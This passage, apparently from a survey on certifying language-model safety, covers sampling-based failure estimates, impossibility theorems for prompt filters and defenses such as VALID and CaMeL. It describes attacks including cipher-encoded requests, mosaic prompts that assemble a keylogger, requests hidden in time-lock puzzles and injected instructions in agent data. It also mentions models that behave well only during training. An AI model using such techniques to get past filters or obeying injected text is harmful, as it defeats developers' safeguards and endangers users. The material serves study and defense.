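The logarithm is the score needed to pass, and $D$ is the average amount by which one response raises the score. A harmless response adds $\ln(p_1/p_0)$, and a harmful one subtracts $\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}$. In the example, $D$ is about 0.000307, so the formula gives about 11,900 queries. Multiplying this by the average number of tokens per exchange gives the expected token use, which would be about six million tokens at 500 per exchange. The formula can also weight response tokens more heavily than prompt tokens, since commercial providers usually charge more for them.

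Reducing the error probability from 5% to 0.05% multiplies the number of queries by only 2.3. Greater precision requires a larger increase, because the number of queries grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the thresholds. For example, moving the upper failure rate from 0.2% to 0.15% raises the number from 11,900 to about 38,700.

Jie Wang acknowledges that the sample counts are classical. The paper adds the conversion to tokens and a lower bound for testers who choose each query based on earlier responses. Under the paper's assumptions, these testers can improve on the sequential test by at most a lower-order amount as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The bound is this close to what the test uses when every prompt has the same failure rate. Real prompts have different failure rates, and for them the bound may be well below what the test uses.

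### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some methods estimate small probabilities without billions of samples. These estimates are weaker than certificates because their accuracy depends on how well the method suits the model.

Angell and colleagues study rare responses to a fixed prompt. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When the team sampled 10,000 responses per request, the model gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests.

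To avoid so much sampling, the team used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it, sampled from that version, and weighted each response to correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful response, that response counts as one hundredth of a failure. In their tests, the estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison excludes requests for which ordinary sampling found nothing harmful, so it does not check the smallest estimates.

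These estimates also depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model write non-adversarial paraphrases of the requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, paraphrasing raised the estimated chance that Phi-4 would respond harmfully from about one in a million to 19%. A test distribution with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk.

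In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study rare prompts by estimating how often a small model would choose a particular next token, under greedy decoding, on text drawn from eight random distributions. They used about 4.3 billion samples per distribution and model to establish the true probabilities, which were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, but limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

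In one comparison of ways to estimate how often a model outputs a given token, importance sampling, which searches for prompts that trigger the token, was more accurate than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal numbers. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling. The better extrapolation method splits each of $n$ internal states into two parts and recombines them in all $n^2$ ways, as if the parts were independent, so about 65,000 real states give 4.3 billion artificial ones.

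One theoretical advantage of extrapolation is that it doesn't need to find a failing prompt. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy. Their experiments were much simpler than real chatbot use. The models had one to four layers, the prompts consisted of independently drawn tokens, and the output was a single token.

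Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimates exactly zero for the rarest outputs, which is dangerous in a safety test, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton had corrected their estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones, much as nine steps with a one-in-ten chance make a one-in-a-billion event. It often did best when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates alike, but the recombination method could do better when underestimates were penalized more. These tests also used small transformers.

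### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how dangerous the worst of many prompts will be, given a much smaller sample. For each test prompt, they measure the probability $p$ that the model shows the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They extend the line to forecast results for larger numbers of prompts.

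Suppose the top 1% of prompts start at a $10^{-6}$ probability of producing harm, and the top 0.1% start at $10^{-4}$. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and for the worst of 100,000 it is about 1.7%. The model could seem safe in a test of 1,000 prompts and still cause harm after release.

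In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous substances. The team used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

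Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted sampled responses that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The straight line is an assumption about the *tail*, the rare prompts with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for many but not all distributions, and only far enough into the tail. If one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that always works, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, in which case the trick would not affect the line.

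Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst risk on unseen prompts and report reliable results. However, they randomly split 25 paraphrases of each request between the test set and the simulated deployment, so almost every request appeared in both. This makes the forecast easier than it would be for requests on new subjects.

### An adversary does not draw prompts at random

All these methods assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but an attacker can send one working prompt repeatedly. If that prompt makes up one in a billion random draws, it adds at most $10^{-9}$ to the average failure rate. C3LLM's adaptive distribution has the same limitation, because it represents an attacker who follows one fixed rule.

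A sufficiently wide distribution could in principle close the gap. If $\mathcal{D}$ gives every prompt in the threat model $S$ a probability of at least $\delta$, then

$$\max_{x \in S} h(x) \le \frac{q}{\delta}$$

Wu and Hilton suggest a similar idea for detecting models that behave well only when they appear to be in training. They would choose a distribution that gives some probability to every possible input and estimate the chance of a catastrophe on an input drawn from it.

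Sampling alone can give a worst-case guarantee only for small threat models. Proving that none of the 1.3 million one-token replacements in a ten-token request fails more than 10% of the time would take about 38 million samples without a failure, which is no better than testing each prompt about 30 times. For the same guarantee over the $10^{102}$ possible 20-token suffixes, the average failure rate $q$ would have to be below $10^{-103}$.

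An average over real attacks can still help a developer decide whether to release a system. Suppose a service receives a million attack prompts a day, and a random sample of 3,000 produces no harmful responses. The developer can then expect at most about 1,000 harmful responses a day, with 95% confidence, as long as the traffic stays the same. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is. Jones and colleagues point out that searching for the worst prompt can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice. They hope that, for many kinds of risk, past usage or a small trial release will represent future queries.

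Attack traffic is probably less stable than most, because people change their prompts when a new system blocks the old ones. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts under such changes. They propose monitoring live traffic and updating the forecast as new prompts arrive, which would make it less sensitive to these shifts. A new jailbreak could still spread before enough examples of it reach the sample.

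## Theorems on the limits of prompt filtering

Sampling can miss a new jailbreak until many people are using it, so a developer would rather have a filter that stops every jailbreak from the start. Several papers claim to prove that this is impossible. Readers can easily confuse three different claims here:

- No perfect filter exists. Every filter, however slow, gets some prompt wrong.
- No efficient filter exists. A filter that is always right would take too long to run.
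- No efficient proof exists for a given filter. The filter may be fast and always right, but nobody can confirm this in a reasonable time.

Any certificate that promises zero failures is false if no perfect filter exists. It may be true if only an efficient proof is missing, but nobody can issue it without that proof.

A filter that blocks every prompt is perfectly safe, so any proof that safe filtering is impossible must assume that the filter has to let harmless prompts through.

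### Vassilev's argument from incompleteness

The broadest claim is that, for any finite set of guardrails, some adversarial prompt will evade them all. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues this in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025). *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026, and NIST announced it in June as a mathematical proof.

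The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that no consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic can prove every true statement. Vassilev uses a version by Gregory Chaitin about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of results. According to Chaitin's theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list among the basic limits of deduction, any formal system can prove such facts only up to some limit. Slightly tidied, the argument runs as follows:

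1. A policy blocks a certain set of prompts. If prompts can have any length, this set is infinite, because an attacker can always put harmless text in front of a blocked prompt.
2. Choose a large number $n$. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one string. For infinitely many blocked prompts, it is therefore true that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than $n$ bits.
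3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt. A search program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. The search program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number $n$, which takes up only about $\log_2 n$ bits (30 bits for a billion). If $n$ is large enough, the program is shorter than $n$ bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly has no program that short. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, although it is true for infinitely many prompts.

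Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. This does not follow, because a filter does not need to prove the statement about program length before it blocks a prompt. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" will block "bomb" followed by a billion random letters, even though an ordinary proof checker cannot verify that this prompt has no short program. The paper also defines the set in step 1 as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the proof covers only prompts that do not get through.

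A filter that blocks every prompt is a finite set of guardrails that no prompt can evade. This refutes the conclusion about evasion but not the theorem, since some statements about program length would still be unprovable. Vassilev could exclude this filter by requiring that harmless prompts get through, but the proof does not use such a requirement.

A stronger version of the argument would start from a question that a filter does have to answer, such as whether a program in the prompt would run forever and tie up a computer. In any sound formal system, some programs that run forever can't be proved to do so. A filter that blocks only what it can prove harmful would let those programs through. A filter could instead block every program unless it can prove within a time limit that the program stops. This filter would block all of those programs along with some harmless ones, so incompleteness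 would make it less useful but not less safe.

Real systems accept prompts only up to a certain length, so the paper also gives a finite version of the theorem. In one of the proof's two cases, each blocked prompt has a program of $n$ bits or fewer that outputs it, so the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. This case therefore does not supply what the theorem requires, a *true* statement that the checker cannot verify. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied here because a checker cannot verify a false statement.

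That case is also hard to avoid. A program can store a prompt and print it, so every prompt has a program only slightly longer than itself. A prompt of a million tokens, at about four characters per token, takes up about 32 million bits, and once $n$ is well above that, the statement is false for every prompt that fits. But step 4 requires $n$ to be larger than the search program, which contains the checker. The weights of a guardrail classifier with 8 billion 16-bit weights take up 128 billion bits in their usual form, so using it as the checker leaves no suitable $n$. With a compact proof checker, some values of $n$ would work, so the finite theorem can probably be repaired, though it would still be about program length.

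The paper also argues informally that a finite set of rules cannot cover the limitless ways language can hide harmful intent, such as metaphor, role-play or pictures made of letters. This argument is a good reason to expect new jailbreaks, but it isn't a proof, because one rule can cover any number of prompts, just as 21 filter checks can cover all $10^{102}$ possible 20-token suffixes.

No one seems to have published a reply to Vassilev's proof yet. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reported the conclusion without questioning it. NIST recommends constant red teaming, regular updates and plans for limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The advice is sensible, but red-teaming results support it much better than the theorem does. The theorem does not rule out any certificate against jailbreaks.

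### Prompts that bring out a rare behaviour

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) studies the model without a filter. It shows that, under certain conditions, a suitable prompt can bring back a bad behaviour that training has made rare but not removed.

They treat the model's text as a mixture of two sources:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

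$P_-$ produces badly behaved text, $P_+$ produces well-behaved text, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. It is as if someone secretly picked one of two writers, and picked the bad one with probability $\alpha$. The more a prompt reads like the bad writer's work, the more likely it is that the bad writer is also responsible for what comes next. After a prompt $s$, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the bad source is

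$$\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \ln\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

The proof builds the prompt by sampling sentences from $P_-$. The theorem assumes that each of these sentences raises the second term by at least $\beta$ on average. It also assumes that the bad source keeps behaving badly after any prompt, with an average score of at most $\gamma$ on a scale from $-1$ (very bad) to 1 (very good). A prompt with the following number of sentences can then bring the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$:

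$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a billion, $\beta$ is 5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The formula gives 5.3, so a six-sentence prompt is enough. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences, as would sampling 1,000 responses each time and keeping the best-behaved one. An opening instruction to behave well helps more, because the required prompt length grows in proportion to the instruction's length.

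Wolf and colleagues tested this on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with safety training. They could not extract the bad source from the model, so they trained a copy to show an unwanted behaviour, such as hostility to immigration, and used text from the copy as prompts. For one behaviour, their measurements predicted that the model would show it after about three sentences, and it did so at roughly that point. The model's default safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that $\beta$ was about five times larger after safety training than before. From this they conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

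The paper's abstract states the result for any behaviour with a nonzero probability, "within the limits of this framework". Those limits exclude any model that reliably returns to good behaviour after reading a long passage of bad text, because such a model contains no source that stays bad after every prompt. The experiment suggests that Llama 2 did not reliably recover in this way, at least for the two fairly mild behaviours tested.

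The theorem does not explicitly assume that the model is useful. A model that always gives the same refusal has $\alpha = 0$, so the theorem does not apply to it. Wolf and colleagues do not prove that a useful model needs a larger $\alpha$, but they point out that ordinary training text contains plenty of bad behaviour for a model to learn.

For models that meet the conditions, the theorem rules out a certificate of good behaviour over prompts of unlimited length. A certificate for short prompts remains possible, but the formula gives only a length sufficient to cause bad behaviour, and shorter prompts may also cause it. The theorem also doesn't rule out filtering, since the prompts in the proof are passages of openly bad text, which a filter might well recognise.

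### Hidden meanings and harmless parts

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) make three arguments about filters that judge what a text means. The arguments have quite different consequences for certificates.

The argument from undecidability uses Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour (unless all programs have it or none do). People ask language models to read and write code, so a filter might have to block all malware and allow all other programs. By Rice's theorem, no filter can do this without error. The requirement to allow all other programs is the usefulness premise, which rules out a filter that blocks all code.

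Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because these have limited memory and limited input length. A program with limited memory must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, so an observer who runs it for long enough can always work out what it does. That may take far too long, and the difficulty of detecting malware shows that the practical problem is serious, but neither point proves that a correct filter cannot exist.

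Their second argument is about codes. A user can shift every letter of a request by three places in the alphabet and tell the model to decode it, answer it and encode the answer in the same way. A filter that checks the answer sees gibberish, but the user can read it. The theorem assumes that:

- the model can apply any reversible code the user describes
- an encoded text is forbidden if the original is forbidden and the user can decode it
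- the filter sees only the output and does not know which codes the user has.

For any output that the filter allows and any text that it forbids, some encoding turns the forbidden text into the allowed output. The allowed output might therefore be the forbidden text in disguise, so the filter should have blocked it. The same reasoning applies to every output, so the filter must allow either everything or nothing. It follows that a safe filter cannot be useful, because it must block everything.

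This standard is extremely strict because it forbids any output that could conceivably be a code for something harmful, even if the code gives the user nothing. A code might turn a bomb recipe into the word "Paris", but a user who can turn "Paris" back into the recipe must already have it. General-purpose codes such as letter shifts and encryption are a more realistic danger. A filter that also reads the prompt can often see the instructions for using the code, and Glukhov and colleagues say their theorem does not cover such filters. The theorem rules out a zero-failure certificate for a filter that sees only outputs, if the model can follow any code and the judge counts every possible hidden meaning.

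The third argument is about what they call *mosaic prompts*. A user who wants a program that secretly records what people type can make three requests in separate conversations:

1. an example of a company email that asks the reader to download an attachment
2. a function that saves keystrokes to a file
3. a function that sends a file to a remote server.

Each has legitimate uses, and the user can combine the results. Even if a filter allowed only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no", the user could still ask for a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions, and the model would have to work out exactly the same text every time.

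The attack works only if the user knows how to put the parts together. Glukhov and colleagues note that getting the letters of the alphabet from a model doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to spell. The filter must also allow the individual requests. Blocking questions about single bits would stop the extreme version of the attack, but blocking every request that could be part of something harmful would make the model nearly useless.

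Even if a certificate correctly guarantees that every response is harmless, a user can use mosaic prompts to assemble something harmful from several responses. A certificate could instead cover everything one user receives, but the user might split the requests between accounts or between different companies' models. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with user monitoring and limits on who can access what.

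### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers want a filter that uses much less compute than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this difference by hiding a request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not.

The proofs use a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The puzzle's creator multiplies two large prime numbers to get $N$, then chooses a number $r$ and a number of steps $t$. The solution is the remainder when $r^{2^t}$ is divided by $N$. A solver who does not know the primes has to start with $r$ and square $t$ times in a row, and using more computers does not help.

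As a toy example, take the primes 7 and 11, so that $N = 77$, with $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. A solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and gets 16. The creator knows the primes and can first divide the exponent, $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$ and keep the remainder. This is 4, so the solution is $2^4 = 16$. When $t$ is very large, this shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

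The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. The attacker feeds these bits to a program that writes innocent prompts. Such a program normally uses random bits to choose between plausible words, so that a 0 might produce "rainy" and a 1 "sunny". Now the choice of words carries the hidden message.
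3. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

A fast filter that could tell these prompts from innocent ones could also tell the hidden bits from random ones, which the puzzle prevents. The filter must therefore either let the hidden requests through or block innocent prompts as well. Ball and colleagues explicitly assume that the filter is useful, meaning that it accepts prompts from the innocent program with high probability. They also assume that this program can write many different prompts and that, although nobody has proved it, the puzzle has no shortcut for people who do not know the primes.

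The theorem shows only that some model can be attacked in this way, not that every model can. An ordinary chatbot isn't built to decode a message from the choice between "rainy" and "sunny". Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed contrived before someone exploited them. In one further version of the theorem, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In another, the model has a public key. In both, the hidden prompts get past any filter that runs in polynomial time, even one slower than the model. Both versions require a model that cooperates with the attacker, which a dishonest developer could build.

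The result rules out certifying, without examining individual models, that a fast filter makes every model safe. It leaves open certifying one filter for one particular model. It also does not cover filters as powerful as the model, or filters that read the model's internal activations, as one of Anthropic's production classifiers does. Ball and colleagues' broader conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety goes further than their theorems.

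Rewording each prompt before the model reads it may not remove a hidden request. Ball and colleagues show that if a text watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden request can survive it too.

Ball and colleagues also prove that for any model, there is another model whose harmful outputs no efficient output filter can distinguish from the original's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. However, the harm in this construction is hidden in a puzzle that no efficient program can solve, so an ordinary user could not read it either. It counts as harm by the theorem's definition. The construction fits consequences that are hard to foresee better than it fits a bomb recipe. The paper's example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

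### Checking one particular system

Brcic and Yampolskiy distinguish limits on deduction, such as Gödel's and Rice's theorems, from intractability, where an answer exists but takes too much computation to find. They conclude that the limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security, but this conclusion is too strong for a single finite system.

A deployed system has fixed weights and limits on the length of its prompts and responses, so in principle someone could add up the probabilities of all the harmful responses to every prompt. If a fixed judge decides which responses are harmful, this would settle whether a certificate is true. A perfect filter also exists in principle, as a list of every prompt to block.

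Checking every possible prompt is infeasible for a general chatbot, which accepts far too many, but it can be practical for a very restricted system. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that accepts only approved prompt templates. If a template had three blanks with 50 options each, it would allow 125,000 prompts, and checking them at one per second would take about 35 hours.

A proof that uses the structure of a system can be far shorter than checking every input, but no known method finds such a proof efficiently for every neural network. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete. If so, a harmful prompt can be confirmed quickly once found, but some safe systems probably have no short proof that no harmful prompt exists. The claim fits older results on verifying neural networks. Yao also calls perfect safety through machine learning logically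 impossible, but a result about how hard safety is to check cannot establish that. A developer may still be able to build a system that is easy to check.

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to define what counts as harmful, and a certificate based on a judge that checks one response at a time would not rule out mosaic prompts, which split a harmful request into parts that each get a harmless-looking response.

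## Guarantees that hold for every prompt

Some guarantees avoid the problem of defining harm. A developer restricts what the system may output or do, using a rule that ordinary software can check, so the proof does not depend on whether the model recognises an attack. The guarantee holds for every prompt, although the restriction means the system can do less. The suffix certificate of Kumar and colleagues, by comparison, covers only attackers who add no more than a fixed number of tokens.

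### Constrained decoding

The simplest restriction is on the output's form. In *constrained decoding*, a developer supplies a grammar, such as "the output is either yes or no". At each step, the decoding program removes every token that cannot lead to a valid output and chooses among the rest. Invalid outputs then have probability zero for every prompt, as long as the response finishes before the length cap.

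The grammar guarantees the form of the output but not its meaning. Suppose a model would refuse to answer a question 97% of the time, answer "yes" 2% of the time, and answer "no" 1% of the time. If the grammar allows only "yes" and "no", the program rescales their probabilities to 67% and 33%, and the model can no longer refuse. A grammar with a free-text field guarantees even less, because the field can contain anything, including harmful instructions.

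A narrow grammar limits how much an attacker can achieve. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that can use a separate model to check whether any of a user's emails contains a meeting request. The answer must be true or false, so a malicious email can make it wrong but can pass on only one bit of information. The limit weakens with more questions, since 20 answers can distinguish about a million messages.

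### Domain certification

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to keep a chatbot on topic, which a grammar cannot do because on-topic and off-topic sentences have the same form. Developers train this small guide model from scratch on permitted text only, such as medical questions and answers. It never receives the user's prompt, so an attacker cannot manipulate it directly.

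Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows:

1. The main model writes a response $y$ to the prompt $x$.
2. The program calculates $L(y|x)$, the probability that the main model gives this response to this prompt, and $G(y)$, the probability that the guide produces the same text without a prompt.
3. It returns the response if
$$\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)} \le k N_y$$
where $N_y$ is the number of tokens in the response and $k$ is a threshold that the developer chooses.
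4. Otherwise it discards the response and tries again. After $T$ failed attempts, it declines to answer.

VALID rejects a response if the main model assigns it a much higher probability than the guide does. The limit on this gap grows with the response's length because the gap usually widens with every token, even for good answers.

For the combined system $M$, Emde and colleagues prove that

$$\forall x: \quad M(y|x) \le 2^{kN_y} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

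The proof has two cases. If VALID accepts $y$, the inequality in step 3 holds, so the main model had at most a $2^{kN_y} G(y)$ chance of writing $y$ on that attempt. There are at most $T$ attempts, so the total chance is at most $T$ times that. If VALID rejects $y$, the system never outputs it for that prompt. The prompt $x$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds whatever the attacker writes. It also holds for any main model, even one with no safety training, provided that $L(y|x)$ is the probability under the decoding strategy actually in use.

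For example, take $k = 2$, $T = 1$ and two ten-token responses. The main model gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token of the medical response 0.05 and each token of a response about tax fraud 0.01.

| | Medical response | Tax fraud response |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
| Guide's probability | $10^{-13}$ | $10^{-20}$ |
| Ratio | about 1,000 | 10 billion |
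| Largest ratio allowed ($2^{20}$) | about 1 million | about 1 million |
| Result | accepted | rejected |
| Upper bound for any prompt | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-14}$ |

An attacker might write "Repeat after me" followed by the text about tax fraud. This could raise the main model's probability of repeating the text to 90%, but it would also push the ratio even further above the limit. VALID accepts the text only for prompts on which the main model would produce it less than about once in $10^{14}$ attempts.

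### Measured bounds and lost answers

Emde and colleagues tested three domains. In each, the guide was a small fraction of the main model's size.

| Permitted domain | Main model | Guide | Forbidden test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 (2B) | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, the Bible and other text |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 (2B) | 109 million parameters | Other news topics, plus the texts above |
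| Medical questions | Llama 3 (8B) | 184 million parameters | Questions on non-medical topics |

With $k$ set so that VALID rejected 10% of permitted test texts, 95% of the forbidden texts in every domain had an upper bound below $10^{-10}$. The *domain certificate* is the highest bound for any text in the forbidden set. For medical questions, VALID with a single attempt rejected 15% of the permitted answers at a domain certificate of $10^{-5}$.

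More attempts recover some of these answers. If each response to a prompt has a 30% chance of being rejected, three attempts lower the chance of no answer to 2.7% but triple the bound.

The team also measured how much certification lowered the score on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions. A question counted as correct only if the main model chose the right option and VALID accepted the reference answer written out in full. The score was 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with a certificate of $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% with one of $10^{-10}$. These figures only approximate what users would experience, since VALID did not check the model's own wording.

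The domain certificate has two weaknesses. It covers only the forbidden texts in the test set, because nobody can list every forbidden text. It also bounds the probability of each response separately, much as BOA's threshold does. For an example service that receives ten requests per second and whose owner can tolerate one forbidden response a year, Emde and colleagues recommend a certificate of about $10^{-9}$. That is enough if only one response is forbidden, but if 1,000 different forbidden responses each had a probability of $10^{-9}$, the service could produce about 315 a year.

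Adding up the bounds for all forbidden responses of length $N$ gives $2^{kN} \cdot T$ times the guide's total probability for them. With $k = 2$ and 100 tokens, $2^{kN}$ is about $10^{60}$, so the guide's total would have to be below $10^{-60}$ for the sum to be an informative bound. Emde and colleagues consider this sum intractable because the forbidden set is enormous and hard to define.

### Why the method suits a narrow assistant

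A medical chatbot does not need to discuss tax fraud, and a guide trained only on medical text assigns such a discussion a very low probability. The guide only has to assign medical text a much higher probability than other text, so it does not need to be good at medicine. Keeping a chatbot on its topic also removes many opportunities for misuse.

But the guide cannot distinguish correct on-topic answers from incorrect ones. Emde and colleagues expect it to miss the difference between similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a dangerous dose could pass as easily as a safe one. It also does not take the question into account. "Once a year" is a good answer about tax returns, but a tax chatbot might give the same answer when asked how often to shower. The bound is also weaker for short responses, because it shrinks as the number of tokens grows. In the example above, it would be 0.16% for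 a forbidden response of two tokens, compared with $10^{-14}$ for one of ten tokens.

For a general assistant, the permitted text would include chemistry, medicine, programming and crime fiction. A guide trained on all of this would assign fairly high probability to most fluent English, including harmful text. In the medical experiment, VALID separated permitted from forbidden text best at $k = 5.35$, which allows the main model's probability for each token to be about 41 times the guide's. At that setting, the bound is below 1 only if the guide's average probability per token is under about 2.4%, and a general guide would often exceed this. A lower $k$ would help only if the guide assigned lower probability to harmful text than to helpful text, but instructions for making a medicine and for making a poison may be too similar for the guide to do so.

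### Restricting actions instead of words

The same approach can restrict what a model does. An *agent* is a system in which a language model calls tools, such as programs that read email, send messages or make payments. Its main security problem is prompt injection through the text it reads.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. It describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

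| Design | Restriction | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Only the choice of action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading untrusted text | The content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a simple answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
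| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads untrusted text, and the planning model handles the results only by name | The values behind the names |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance | The data that the program processes |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action chosen before the deletion |

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and can send email, a malicious file could make it send other documents to the attacker. Map-reduce prevents this by having a separate model read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most be wrongly counted as an invoice.

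### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute designs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its operation:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. It never sees untrusted text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a second model without tools extracts it.
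3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Values calculated from other values inherit their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies and either allows or blocks the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting. The program has three steps: read the chat, extract the address and send the message. An attacker who posts in the chat cannot make the agent send a payment, because the program has no payment step. The attacker can still trick the second model, which extracts the address, into returning the wrong one. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would stop this, but it would also block messages to Bob's real address, which comes from the same chat.

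*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first protection *control-flow integrity*, meaning that the agent follows a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan the agent takes but cannot add a branch. The policies also protect data, for example by blocking any email that would send private information to someone without permission to read it.

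In the general form of a certificate, the threat model is all possible untrusted text, the judge checks whether a tool call violates the plan or a policy, and $p$ is zero. The guarantee holds even if both models follow every malicious instruction in their input. It assumes that the interpreter works correctly, the tags are right, and the policies forbid what they should.

The guarantee does not ensure that the text the agent shows to the user or puts in a message is true or harmless. Costa and colleagues point out that a malicious email could make the second model return an empty summary. It could also make the summary false. CaMeL also trusts the user, so it offers no protection when the user is the attacker, for example when they ask for bomb-making instructions.

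### Results with and without the protection

Most tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, which also tags data and checks policies before tool calls. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The task completion rates come from runs without attacks.

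| System | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, which is the ordinary agent under the same checks. Compared with the unprotected agent, average completion across the four environments fell sharply, from 84% to 50%.

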